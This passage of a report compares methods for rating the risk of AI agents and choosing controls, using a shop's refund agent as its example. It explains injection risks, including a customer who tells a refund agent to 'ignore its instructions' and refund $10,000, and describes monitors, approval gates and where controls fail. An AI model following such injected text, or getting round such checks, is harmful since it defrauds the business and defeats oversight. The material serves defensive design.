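They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their sample decision-support system, which advises people who make the final decision, scores 3 for data sensitivity because some such systems read medical or financial records. Its average score is only 1.42, so averaging the scores with a cut-off of 1.5 would have classified it as low risk. They also argue that an early warning gives developers time to build in safeguards, and that products built to a strict standard will be better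 prepared when binding rules take effect.

The first argument is strong for a property that can cause serious harm largely on its own. For example, medical records are sensitive whether or not the agent has long-term memory. The argument is weaker for properties that are dangerous only in combination. An agent that sorts public news articles into folders all day without supervision scores 3 for autonomy and is therefore rated high risk, although the worst it can do is misfile an article. IMDA would count autonomy as a reason to expect more mistakes, but would still assess how much harm those mistakes could do. The TrustX rubric lists factors that affect the likelihood of mistakes alongside factors that affect their harm, and under the highest-score rule a single factor of either kind can determine the risk level.

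### Highest score, average or product

Other methods let a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another. *SkillVetBench* (2026) rates "skills" (add-ons for agents) from 0 to 3 on five dimensions and combines the ratings in a weighted sum from 0 to 10. Irreversibility, or whether effects can be undone, has a weight of 1.5 out of a total of 9. A skill with the worst possible score for irreversibility and 0 for everything else would therefore get about 1.7 out of 10.

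Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, use an average to rate threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They start with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0–10 scale for the severity of software flaws. They then rate ten agent-specific factors, such as tool use and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 and add them up. The final score is

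(CVSS score + sum of agent factors) / 2 × 0.97

where 0.97 is a small discount for attacks that researchers have demonstrated but not seen in real use. One threat is that an agent reuses a valid payment authorization. Its CVSS score is 8.9, at the top of the high band. Its agent factors add up to only 4.0 when a single agent is involved, so the final score is 6.3, which is medium. The flaw is just as severe as before, but the average makes it look milder because the attack owes little to the agent's special features. This is the effect Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

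A third option is to multiply. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses four factors:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organization depends on the system, permission is what the system can read, write or run, and impact is the most harm one incident could plausibly cause. Multiplying these factors fits the idea that they interact, since broad permissions matter more in an agent that acts without approval.

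The original refund agent could reasonably score 2 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 1 for impact, for a product of 12. Restricting refunds and email lowers permission to 2 and the product to 8. An assessor who scores the impact as 2 would get 24 and 16. Disagreements at the bottom of the scale change the product most, because raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles it, while raising a score from 2 to 3 increases it by only half.

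The published method contains errors and gaps. The text refers to a five-point scale, but the printed scale has three points. Its example of a dangerous system, an agent that can change who has access to what in a live environment, scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The product is 54, but the Cloud Security Alliance prints 48, a number that no four scores from 1 to 3 can produce. An earlier summary of the method, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), also gives 48. The method doesn't state where low ends and medium begins either, so a shop with a score of 12 has to rely on the written examples. One example, a support chatbot that issues refunds by preset rules, is close to the refund agent. The Cloud Security Alliance rates the chatbot medium because the company could lose money but could correct the mistake, whereas the TrustX rule rates the original refund agent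 high.

The table compares the three rules on the same scores, using the refund agent and three of the TrustX sample profiles. For the multiplication rule, it multiplies all twelve scores, although the Cloud Security Alliance would multiply only its own four.

| Agent | Highest score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | 3 | 1.42 | 24 |
| Refund agent, restricted | 2 | 1.67 | 256 |
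| Refund agent, original | 3 | 1.83 | 576 |
| Physical agent, such as a driverless car | 3 | 1.92 | 648 |
| Tool-using agent, such as one that queries databases | 3 | 2.08 | 4,608 |

The average and the product both rank the database agent above the driverless car, which few people would accept. The car has four 3s, including blast radius and reversibility, but also several 1s, for instance because it doesn't supervise other agents. The database agent has only two 3s but a 2 almost everywhere else. The highest-score rule avoids this ranking only by putting both systems at the same level, along with the decision-support system and the original refund agent.

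Averaging is also unreliable because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 only indicate an order. The rubric doesn't establish that high is as far from medium as medium is from low. An agent with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 averages 1.5, and one with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1 averages 1.75, so the second looks riskier. If high were scored as 5 instead of 3, the first agent would average 2 and look riskier, even though neither agent had changed. The highest-score rule rates the first agent as riskier in both cases because it uses only the order of the scores.

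The highest score is a poor measure of progress. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) scored five open-source AI projects and recalculated the results as if certain controls were at full strength. The overall risk index fell from 198 to 184 in one project and from 324 to 266 in another. The highest single risk score did not change, because it depended on controls outside the group they had strengthened. A manager who tracked only that score would have seen no improvement, but the overall index alone might not have revealed the remaining weakness.

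The shop's safest option is probably to base the risk level on the highest score and list all the scores beside it. The Cloud Security Alliance gives similar advice about its own method, since two systems whose scores have the same product can be risky for different reasons.

### Whether assessors agree

Someone has to supply the scores for all of these rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their rubric differently and get different results, but do not measure how often this happens. Evidence on this from related methods is mixed.

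Aviv and colleagues report the most encouraging result. Eight outside raters, half from universities and half from industry, scored threats from a set of 25. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors without seeing the resulting severity band. Pairs of raters reached the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80, but with so few threats its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters also had practice examples and a fixed description of each system, which a busy team may not have. Because the bands come from an average of many inputs, raters could disagree about several factors and still reach the same band.

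Under the highest-score rule, a single scoring mistake can change a system's risk level. The restricted refund agent, for example, has eight scores of 2. Suppose an assessor has a 5% chance of marking each of them as 3 by mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. One mistake would make the agent high risk, though it would raise the average score by only 0.08.

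One way to prevent such slips is to leave less to the assessor's judgment. Huang and colleagues tie each score to a specific piece of evidence, such as a configuration file or a scan report. They also formally verified the software that turns scores into risk ratings, so the same scores always produce the same result. But a person still reads the evidence and assigns the score, and the verification doesn't prevent two people from scoring the same evidence differently.

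Some disagreement arises because raters work from different evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how mature an agent is, compared repeated assessments of the same agents. When a second panel of judges used a different evidence file, the two panels agreed on 84% of the individual ratings they both gave, but on the final level in only 11 of 22 cases. When the second panel used the same file, the final level matched in all 8 cases. The samples are small, but they suggest that the shop should settle the facts about its agent before asking anyone to score it.

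Unclear definitions also cause inconsistent ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. Problems with the metrics explained the inconsistency better than the raters' experience did, so hiring more senior assessors may not help much. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) found similar trouble with the EU AI Act when employees of a large company classified their own AI systems. Terms such as "safety component" confused them, and 21 of 67 people in the main trial reported difficulty with particular questions. People whose systems were still in development, with features undecided, often struggled to classify them confidently. The study did not test whether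 two people would classify the same system the same way.

The shop can remove some of this uncertainty by writing down the fact behind each score and defining the vague words before scoring starts. The first word to define is "regulated", because if it covers ordinary names and addresses, every agent that can look up a customer will be high risk, and the shop will need the individual scores to tell those agents apart.

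## How a risk level determines the required controls

The shop now has a risk level for its refund agent, but it still has to determine which controls that level requires. The two main ways to do this are baselines and risk registers. A baseline is a starting list of controls for every system at a given level, which the organization then adjusts. A risk register is a list of things that can go wrong, each with its own controls, and a team works through the entries that apply to its agent. US federal agencies start from baselines, while the GovTech framework uses a register.

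### The US federal baselines

NIST (2006) traces the federal method to FISMA, a law that called for standards to grade government information systems by risk and set minimum security requirements for each grade. The first standard, FIPS 199 (February 2004), requires agencies to rate each system as low, moderate or high impact for confidentiality (keeping data from people who shouldn't see it), integrity (keeping data correct) and availability (keeping the system working).

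The three ratings can differ, so a second standard, FIPS 200, uses the highest as the level of the whole system. *Selecting security control baselines*, a copy of older NIST guidance, calls this the "high water mark" and writes a system's security category (SC) as

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

If a federal agency ran the refund agent, it might choose

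SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

A leak of customers' addresses or a series of false refunds would do serious harm, but staff could pay refunds by hand if the agent stopped working. The highest rating is moderate, so the agent is a moderate-impact system. The TrustX rule also uses the highest score, but its scores combine impact with likelihood. The federal ratings are based only on impact, so an agency cannot lower a system's level by arguing that an attack is improbable.

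The level then determines the starting list of controls. NIST SP 800-53B sets out one security baseline for each level, plus a privacy baseline for every system. According to the compliance company Secureframe, the low baseline has 149 controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control), the moderate baseline has 287, and the high baseline has 370. If the agency decided that a leak and a false refund would both do only limited harm, its system would move from moderate to low, and its list would have 138 fewer items.

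A baseline is hard to game and easy to audit because everyone at the same level starts from the same list, but it ignores differences between systems at that level. A document archive and the refund agent could both be moderate-impact systems and start with the same 287 items, although only the agent could be persuaded to pay out money. NIST therefore provides guidance on tailoring, which means adjusting the baseline to the system. For example, the agency might argue for lighter backup requirements because the agent's moderate level comes only from its confidentiality and integrity ratings.

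### NIST's planned overlays for agents

Tailoring controls separately for every agent would take a lot of work, and different teams would make different choices. An overlay avoids this by providing controls already tailored for a whole kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that result from tailoring a baseline.

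NIST proposed a series of AI overlays in August 2025. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and controls for AI developers. The project got its present name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In early December the page listed the original concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI, but no published overlay for single agents or multi-agent systems.

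Until NIST finishes its overlays, an agency that deploys an agent must work out for itself how controls written for ordinary software apply to a model that reads email from strangers. The finished overlays may still leave gaps, because NIST focuses them on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an agent can issue a wrongful refund without compromising any of the three.

### From capabilities to controls in the GovTech framework

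The GovTech framework starts with the agent's capabilities. Khoo and colleagues list 13 in three groups: cognitive (such as planning), interaction (such as making business transactions) and operational (such as running code). The refund agent arguably has six. It plans, chooses its own tools, converses with customers, sends official communications, makes business transactions and queries stored data.

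The team then looks up the risks in the register. Each entry needs a source in the agent, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The source can be a capability, a component such as the model or its memory, or part of the design such as access controls. The agent may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. Khoo and colleagues recommend keeping only risks supported by research or real cases, which prevents the register from filling with far-fetched scenarios.

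Their draft register has 46 risks. Of these, 18 come from components and design, which every agent has. The refund agent's six capabilities add 17, for a total of 35 to assess. Some will turn out not to matter. For example, errors can't spread between agents because the shop runs only one.

Next, the team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. A risk that reaches the organization's minimum scores is "relevant", and the team must address it. The scales in GovTech's *For Governance Teams*, the framework's guide for organizations, include dollar figures for impact:

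| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, or major irreversible harm to people | Almost certain, needs only basic access |
| 4 | $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm | Likely, seen in comparable systems |
| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Below $10,000, no harm to people | Unlikely, may need insider knowledge |
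| 1 | Negligible | Rare, needs an improbable combination of factors |

The framework gives each relevant risk controls at three levels of necessity. Teams must implement Level 0 (cardinal) controls as written but may adapt Level 1 (standard) controls. Level 2 (best practice) controls are recommended for high-risk systems. The steps grade each risk but not the agent as a whole, so the shop would need something like the TrustX rule to decide whether Level 2 applies.

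For unauthorized transactions, the refund agent's most obvious danger, the relevant controls in the draft are:

| Control | Level |
|---|---|
| The agent only proposes transactions, and a separate controller executes them | 1 |
| The user confirms each transaction | 1 |
| Someone confirms through a separate channel when a transaction looks risky | 2 |
| Fraud detection checks the agent's proposals | 2 |

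None of these is mandatory. By contrast, putting markers around untrusted text and instructing the model to treat it only as data is a Level 0 control, though it still relies on the model's judgment. Giving an agent only the permissions it needs is Level 1, but limiting the scope of its access tokens (the digital keys that let it use other systems) is Level 0.

The draft also contains two nearly identical rules at different levels. Human approval before "high-impact actions" is Level 1 in several places, but human confirmation before "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" is Level 0 in the entry on misusing tools. The refund agent chooses its own tools, so on a strict reading the Level 0 rule applies and the shop cannot adapt it. Khoo and colleagues call their list of controls tentative, and an organization that adopts it should resolve such conflicts before its developers encounter them.

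The levels also don't correspond to legal requirements. Declaring that a message comes from an AI is only Level 2, although the EU AI Act requires chatbots to make this clear to users. The shop has to add its legal duties separately.

Finally, the team assesses the residual risk. Khoo and colleagues mention two common sources. An injection detector trained on past attacks may miss a new one, and two capabilities may be more dangerous together than either is alone. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the team needs further measures, possibly non-technical ones.

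### The research agent and the coding agent

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. One searches the web and writes research reports. The other builds simple web apps for people who can't program and deploys them to a staging environment.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact score | 3 | 3 |
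| Minimum likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Resulting controls | 17 | No figure given |

For the research agent, prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so it counts as a relevant risk. The controls for this risk include detecting injections, filtering web content before it enters the prompt, and searching through a structured interface instead of copying whole pages.

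The method reduces the work. The research agent's team has to address about a quarter of the applicable risks, and the coding agent's team about half. But the coding agent has more capabilities and its owner chose a lower, more cautious likelihood threshold, so the example doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference.

The totals also don't match the register in the same paper. An appendix scores the research agent on 28 rows instead of 38 and marks nine risks as relevant instead of ten. Only three of those nine are among the ten in the main text. The ten also include risks numbered 53 and 54, but the register stops at 46, so the main text may refer to an earlier, longer register. The figures illustrate how the filter works, but readers can't reproduce them from the published register. Khoo and colleagues also say that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

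A bigger problem is that the appendix scores some risks with their controls already in place. The risk of an untrusted model gets a likelihood of 1 because the agent uses models from trusted providers. The risk of untrusted text in the system's instructions also gets a 1 because the agent marks such text off with delimiters. Both risks then fall below the threshold, so the process no longer requires the controls that made them unlikely. A later team could switch to a cheaper model from an unknown developer without violating any requirement on its list.

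Controls can change a risk's score, just as the grade for sending email depends on the address allow-list. The shop should therefore score each risk twice, first without controls to decide which ones it needs, and then with them to estimate the residual risk.

### When a rare catastrophe falls below the threshold

In both examples, a risk must pass a threshold on both scales. A catastrophic risk that scores 5 for impact but 1 for likelihood would therefore be irrelevant to both agents, and neither team would have to address it.

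GovTech offers three sample thresholds for organizations with different appetites for risk. Under the "conservative" threshold, for fields such as healthcare and finance, a risk is relevant if its impact and likelihood scores are both at least 3, or if its impact is at least 4 regardless of likelihood. The "moderate" threshold, for businesses such as online shops, requires both scores to be at least 3. The "aggressive" threshold, for internal tools and young startups, requires either an impact of at least 4 with a likelihood of at least 3, or an impact of 5 regardless of likelihood.

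| Impact, likelihood | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive | Research agent's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | Relevant | Dropped | Relevant | Dropped |
| 4, 2 | Relevant | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3, 3 | Relevant | Relevant | Dropped | Dropped |
| 2, 5 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The moderate threshold drops a catastrophic risk that the aggressive one keeps, which is surely not what a moderately cautious company wants. Suppose the shop faces a 1% chance per year that someone steals the payment system's credentials and takes $2 million, and a 30% chance of losing $20,000 to ordinary refund fraud. The expected losses are $20,000 a year from the theft and $6,000 from the fraud. The moderate threshold would keep the fraud and drop the theft, although the theft costs more than three times as much on average and could bankrupt the shop.

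A minimum likelihood can have an exception for the worst outcomes without adding much work. The moderate threshold keeps nine of the 25 possible pairs of scores, and keeping everything with an impact of 5 adds only two more. The usual argument for a minimum is that people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any system, and a team that has to guard against all of them will have less time for common problems. That concern is fair, but the team would only have to address the added risks in proportion, which for the stolen credentials might just mean storing them where the agent can't read them.

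The thresholds can also exclude frequent small losses. A hijacked refund case costs the shop at most $6,000, which scores 2 for impact, so it doesn't meet any of the three sample thresholds even if it is almost certain to happen. But an attacker who succeeds once will probably try again. Two cases could cost $12,000, which scores 3, and 17 could cost $102,000, which scores 4. The shop should therefore score the total loss it could suffer before anyone noticed the attack, rather than the loss from a single case. It should also adjust the dollar figures, as GovTech advises, since $10,000 matters much more to a small shop than to a bank.

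### Replacing or waiving a control

Whichever method the shop uses, some controls on the list will not suit its agent. Controls are easiest to leave out when the risk they address cannot arise. For example, the refund agent cannot run code, so it doesn't need an isolated environment for that. The shop should record the reason, because it stops being valid if someone later gives the agent that ability.

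Some controls address a real risk but are impractical for an organization to adopt. GovTech advises organizations in this position to find an alternative that reduces the risk by a similar amount with the resources they have. For example, one baseline control is to log all model inputs and outputs in a central logging system. A small organization without such a system could write the logs to files and have its security team review them every week until it can afford something better. Although teams are supposed to adopt Level 0 controls like this one as they stand, GovTech evidently means that teams must keep the logs but can choose the software.

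The substitute keeps the record but slows the response. If the agent starts paying false refunds just after a review, nobody may notice for a week. A log cannot stop a payment, so whether the substitute is good enough depends on what else limits the losses.

GovTech also adapts the rule on human approval. In its example for a company that uses the messaging service Slack, a manager approves transactions above $1,000 and a director approves those above $10,000. These thresholds would not protect the refund agent, because an attacker's 12 payments of $500 would each fall below $1,000. A limit on the total paid per case would work better. In GovTech's example for a financial firm, two people approve every transaction, which would also catch the 12 payments if the approvers read each request.

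LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, which reproduces the register with longer descriptions, explains how human approval should work. The agent pauses, and the approver sees the proposed action, the reason for it and its possible consequences. The agent must not be able to bypass approval, and the system logs every decision. A replacement for human approval should preserve as many of these properties as possible.

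Some controls fail because their wording assumes a different kind of agent. Asking the user to confirm each transaction protects a traveler whose agent is about to book the wrong flight, but not a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the user is the one asking for the money and will confirm. The shop has a good case for dropping this control and using a separate transaction controller instead, which could check that the order exists, the refund doesn't exceed the price, and nobody has already refunded the order.

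A replacement control is therefore adequate only if it stops the same failure in this particular agent. High cost or inconvenience is a reason to look for a replacement, but it does not reduce the risk. If the shop finds no adequate replacement and wants to go ahead anyway, it is waiving the control. Someone with the authority to accept the loss should then sign the waiver, which should have an end date.

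US federal rules distinguish more sharply between tailoring requirements and waiving them. Agencies may tailor their baselines to change how they meet the requirements, but a version of FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, states that FISMA has no provision for waiving mandatory standards.

Banking guidance offers a useful approach to temporary exceptions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people affected and consider compensating controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. For the refund agent, this could mean limiting each refund to $50 until the transaction controller is ready.

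### Which requirements are binding

NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 200)* requires federal agencies to apply the controls in SP 800-53 and gave them one year to comply. Private organizations may use the baselines but don't have to. The GovTech framework is also voluntary, so the "must" in Level 0 is binding only where a governance team has made it so. The framework does have official support, since IMDA's national framework refers readers to it for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

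US bank regulators have left agents out of their main guidance on models. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a new text, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. It covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative and agentic AI, which a footnote excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, although regulators may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

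A bank's agents are still subject to controls. The same footnote says that the bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for tools outside the guidance. A bank that wanted to run the refund agent would therefore have to choose its own method, perhaps one of those above. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described a request for information on generative and agentic AI as still planned.

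SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a separate promise about their own controls when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Its first layer is internal controls, and the layers above it are an internal team, an outside auditor and board oversight. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), the internal controls should monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.

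The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for the technical controls by December 31, 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House saying that the companies committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027. The companies will set these standards for their own models, so the standards may make the model inside the refund agent safer, but they will not require the shop to limit refunds or restrict the addresses its agent can email.

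## Prevention, detection and reversal as kinds of control

A substitute for a missing control has to stop the same failure, and whether it can depends partly on when it acts. Prevention stops a harmful event before it takes effect. Detection reveals that an event is happening or has already happened, and reversal undoes some or all of its effects. The refund agent needs different controls of each kind for different harms:

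| Harm | Prevention | Detection | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refund | Refund limit, approval before payment | Alert on repeated refunds to one account | Recall of the payment, if the money is still there |
| Customer addresses sent to a stranger | Address allow-list, limits on lookups | Log of outgoing email | None |
| Wrong promise to a customer | Fixed wording for common replies | Staff read a sample of emails | Correction, though the shop may have to honor the promise |

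Detection doesn't undo harm by itself, but it can help people prevent more. For example, an alert about a leaked address can prompt someone to halt the agent before the next leak.

The law-firm blog Data Protection Report argued in April 2026 that after-the-fact detection is "the wrong layer to lean on", comparing it to treating aviation safety as mostly a matter of investigating crashes. The comparison fits leaked addresses, which nobody can take back, better than it fits a mistaken $20 refund. The shop may find it cheaper to recover or absorb a few such refunds than to check every payment in advance.

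### Expected harm as a product

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer a way to compare the three kinds of control. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in their own names and not for it. They adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the debt lost times the amount owed. For an agent, the formula becomes

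expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius is a quantity here, such as the number of dollars or customer records that an action can reach.

The accumulation formula for repeated trials gives the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the hazard (the chance of a harmful action at each step) and *T* is the number of steps. Nagaraj and Lee use 12 steps, which happens to match the refund agent's cap on tool calls. With a hazard of 0.004, the probability is about 4.7%. If an attack raises the hazard to 0.18, the probability rises to about 91%.

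Doubling the number of steps always raises the probability of at least one failure by a factor of less than two, contrary to Nagaraj and Lee's remark that the increase is more than proportional when the hazard is small. If *p* is the probability over the original steps, the probability over twice as many is 2*p* − *p*², which is below 2*p*. Going from 12 steps to 24 at a hazard of 0.004 raises it from 4.7% to 9.2%. Longer unsupervised runs are still riskier, but each extra step adds slightly less to the probability than the one before.

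Severity depends on how much of the harm someone can repair:

severity = magnitude × (1 − *ψ*)

where *ψ* is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. Suppose the shop notices 60% of false refunds in time and recovers the money in half of those cases. Then *ψ* is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the shop loses 70% of the money on average. Perfect detection would raise *ψ* only to 0.5, because the shop would still fail to recover half of what it noticed. For a leaked address the chance of a remedy is zero, so *ψ* is zero however good the detection is.

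Reversal can therefore replace prevention when the harm is repairable and someone will notice it in time. Halving the share of money the shop fails to recover reduces its average loss as much as halving the chance of a false refund. Reversal becomes a weaker substitute for prevention as the remedy becomes less likely to work.

### Attacks that worsen every factor

It also fails if the shop estimates each factor separately and multiplies the averages. An attack makes harmful actions more likely, and it may also hide its traces and reach more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer cases with this pattern, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates from real agents. In the 3% of cases under attack, the hazard for financial harm rose from 0.004 to 0.18, *ψ* fell from 0.85 to 0.25 and the blast radius grew by a factor of 2.5.

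Treating the factors as independent gave an expected loss of $838 per case, less than half the true average of $1,775 in the simulation.

Two of the factors are enough to show why. Averaged over all cases, the chance of a harmful action is about 7.3% and the share of money not recovered is about 16.8%. Multiplying these averages suggests that the shop loses about 1.2% of the value at stake, or $6 on a $500 refund. But in attacked cases, the chance of harm is 91% and the shop fails to recover 75% of the money. Calculating the loss separately for ordinary and attacked cases, then averaging the results, gives about 2.7%, or $14.

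The error is worse for rare, large losses. One simulated case in 1,000 lost more than $373,084, or 210 times the average, and 98% of the worst 1% of cases were attacks. The shop should therefore estimate how well it could recover money from an attacker. Its recovery record after honest mistakes will look much better, because a customer who was accidentally refunded twice usually has no reason to hide it.

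### A limit on what detection and reversal can do

Because the average can hide such losses, Nagaraj and Lee also consider *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. They prove that for some irreversible harms, no amount of detection or reversal can bring this figure down to an acceptable level. The theorem uses four quantities:

- *θ* (theta) is the smallest loss that one irreversible event causes.
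- *p*\* is the highest chance of such an event in a single case, across all the attack scenarios the organization plans for.
- *τ* (tau) sets which cases count as the worst. With *τ* = 0.99, they are the worst 1%.
- *B* is the largest expected shortfall the organization will accept.

Without prevention, the expected shortfall in the worst scenario is at least

*θ* × min{1, *p*\* / (1 − *τ*)}

If this is more than *B*, the organization needs prevention. The "min" covers events so common that every worst case contains one. The average loss is then at least *θ*.

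In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, an irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000, *p*\* is about 0.0059 and *τ* is 0.99. Out of 100,000 cases, about 590 contain such a transfer, and the worst 1% is 1,000 cases. Even if the other 410 cost nothing, the average over those 1,000 is 590 × $50,000 / 1,000, or $29,500. (Nagaraj and Lee get $29,708 from an unrounded *p*\*.) The organization accepts only $2,500, so it needs a preventive control. The simulated average was higher, at $147,979, because most transfers were well above the $50,000 minimum.

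The shop can do the same calculation before it builds anything. Suppose an attacker could hijack 0.2% of cases and withdraw the full $6,000 before anyone reacted. The minimum is $6,000 × 0.002 / 0.01, or $1,200. If the shop accepts no more than $500, better alerts won't help, but a rule that limits total refunds to $1,000 per case would lower the minimum to $200. A design with a low minimum may still be unsafe, since other losses add to it.

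The hardest input to obtain is *p*\*, because irreversible events are rare and attackers try things that past records would not predict. Nagaraj and Lee call this kind of estimation the central empirical obstacle to their approach. The shop could still work backwards. With a $6,000 loss and a limit of $500, prevention becomes necessary once *p*\* exceeds about 0.083%, or one case in 1,200. A manager may find it easier to judge whether attacks could be that common than to name an exact rate.

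### Whether review can stop an irreversible action

The theorem assumes that review and reversal have no effect on irreversible events. This is true of reversal by definition, and of any review that happens after the event, such as reading yesterday's payment log. But a person who must approve a payment before the software sends it can stop an irreversible transfer, and so can a fraud check at the same point.

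In Nagaraj and Lee's first simulation, reviewers examine the most suspicious actions, up to a limited capacity, and block 90% of the harmful ones they examine, including irreversible transfers. More review reduces the chance of a catastrophe in this simulation, but more reversal does not. The later theorem assumes that reviewers cannot block irreversible actions. The paper's practical advice is less strict than that assumption. It counts sending an irreversible action through a separate path with its own authorization as prevention, but if a person gives that authorization, they are reviewing the action.

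They acknowledge the weakness. If review blocks an irreversible action with probability *q*, the minimum falls to (1 − *q*) times its former value. They describe the theorem's strong form as a claim about how a particular system is built, and say the system's designers must defend that claim.

The weaker version still requires reviewers to block a large share of transfers. With *q* = 0.9, the minimum in the worked example falls from $29,708 to $2,971, still above the $2,500 limit. To meet the limit, reviewers would have to block at least 91.6% of the transfers. If they miss large and small transfers equally often, they would have to block about 98.3% to bring the simulated $147,979 under the limit.

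The number of cases also matters. In the first simulation, even the most intensive review left a 0.066% chance of an unblocked catastrophe per case, which is about 660 irreversible catastrophes a year at a million cases a year. A more accurate conclusion than the theorem's is that a control against an irreversible harm has to act before the harm occurs and be reliable enough for the number of cases. A rule that makes the action impossible meets both conditions, provided the rule is correct. Approval before payment meets the first, but whether it meets the second depends on how well people review.

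### Rules, models and the last word on an action

A preventive control can be rule-enforced or model-based. Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud company AWS and Eric Johnson of the security training organization SANS Institute wrote guidance with three AWS specialists in 2026. "The model is never the control," they write, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Their most important measure is default-deny, which means that software refuses every tool call unless a rule permits it. Under their guidance, high-impact actions go to a person regardless of the system's confidence, and low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

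They also recommend measures for detection and reversal, such as keeping backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach them and automatically suspending an agent when it crosses a threshold. The suspension should revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, disable its tools and restrict its data, all at once. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse adds that some behavior calls for immediate containment and some for human judgment. Default-deny works from the first day, but detection takes time to set up. The guidance advises collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behavior before tuning the alerts, and the agent may be running during that time.

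Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, add that a model update can change how an agent follows a written refund limit, which is another reason not to rely on one. Their demonstration agent also handles refunds, and a customer with a damaged $149 order tells it to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. Saboo and Dong put their checks outside the model. The agent signs each database entry with its own cryptographic key, and the database rejects entries whose signatures don't match. A background scan later rechecks the stored entries and would reveal if someone had changed $149 to $10,000 directly in the database.

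The signature proves which agent made the entry, but a deceived agent would still sign a false refund. Stopping the refund requires checking its amount. The demonstration enforces a crude check in code, blocking any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the text "149.00". In a real shop, this would block correct refunds on most other orders, yet it would allow a $9,000 refund if "149.00" appeared elsewhere in the command. The shop's transaction controller would avoid both errors by comparing the refund with the order price.

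*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives models a larger role and argues that neither rules nor models are sufficient alone. The first layer is a policy engine, ordinary software that checks each action before it happens. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. It can also consider earlier steps, such as by blocking external email after the agent has read something from a suspicious source. But rules are hard to write for a large number of actions, and they miss context. An agent that sends an email after reading a document could be sending a summary the user wanted or stealing the document.

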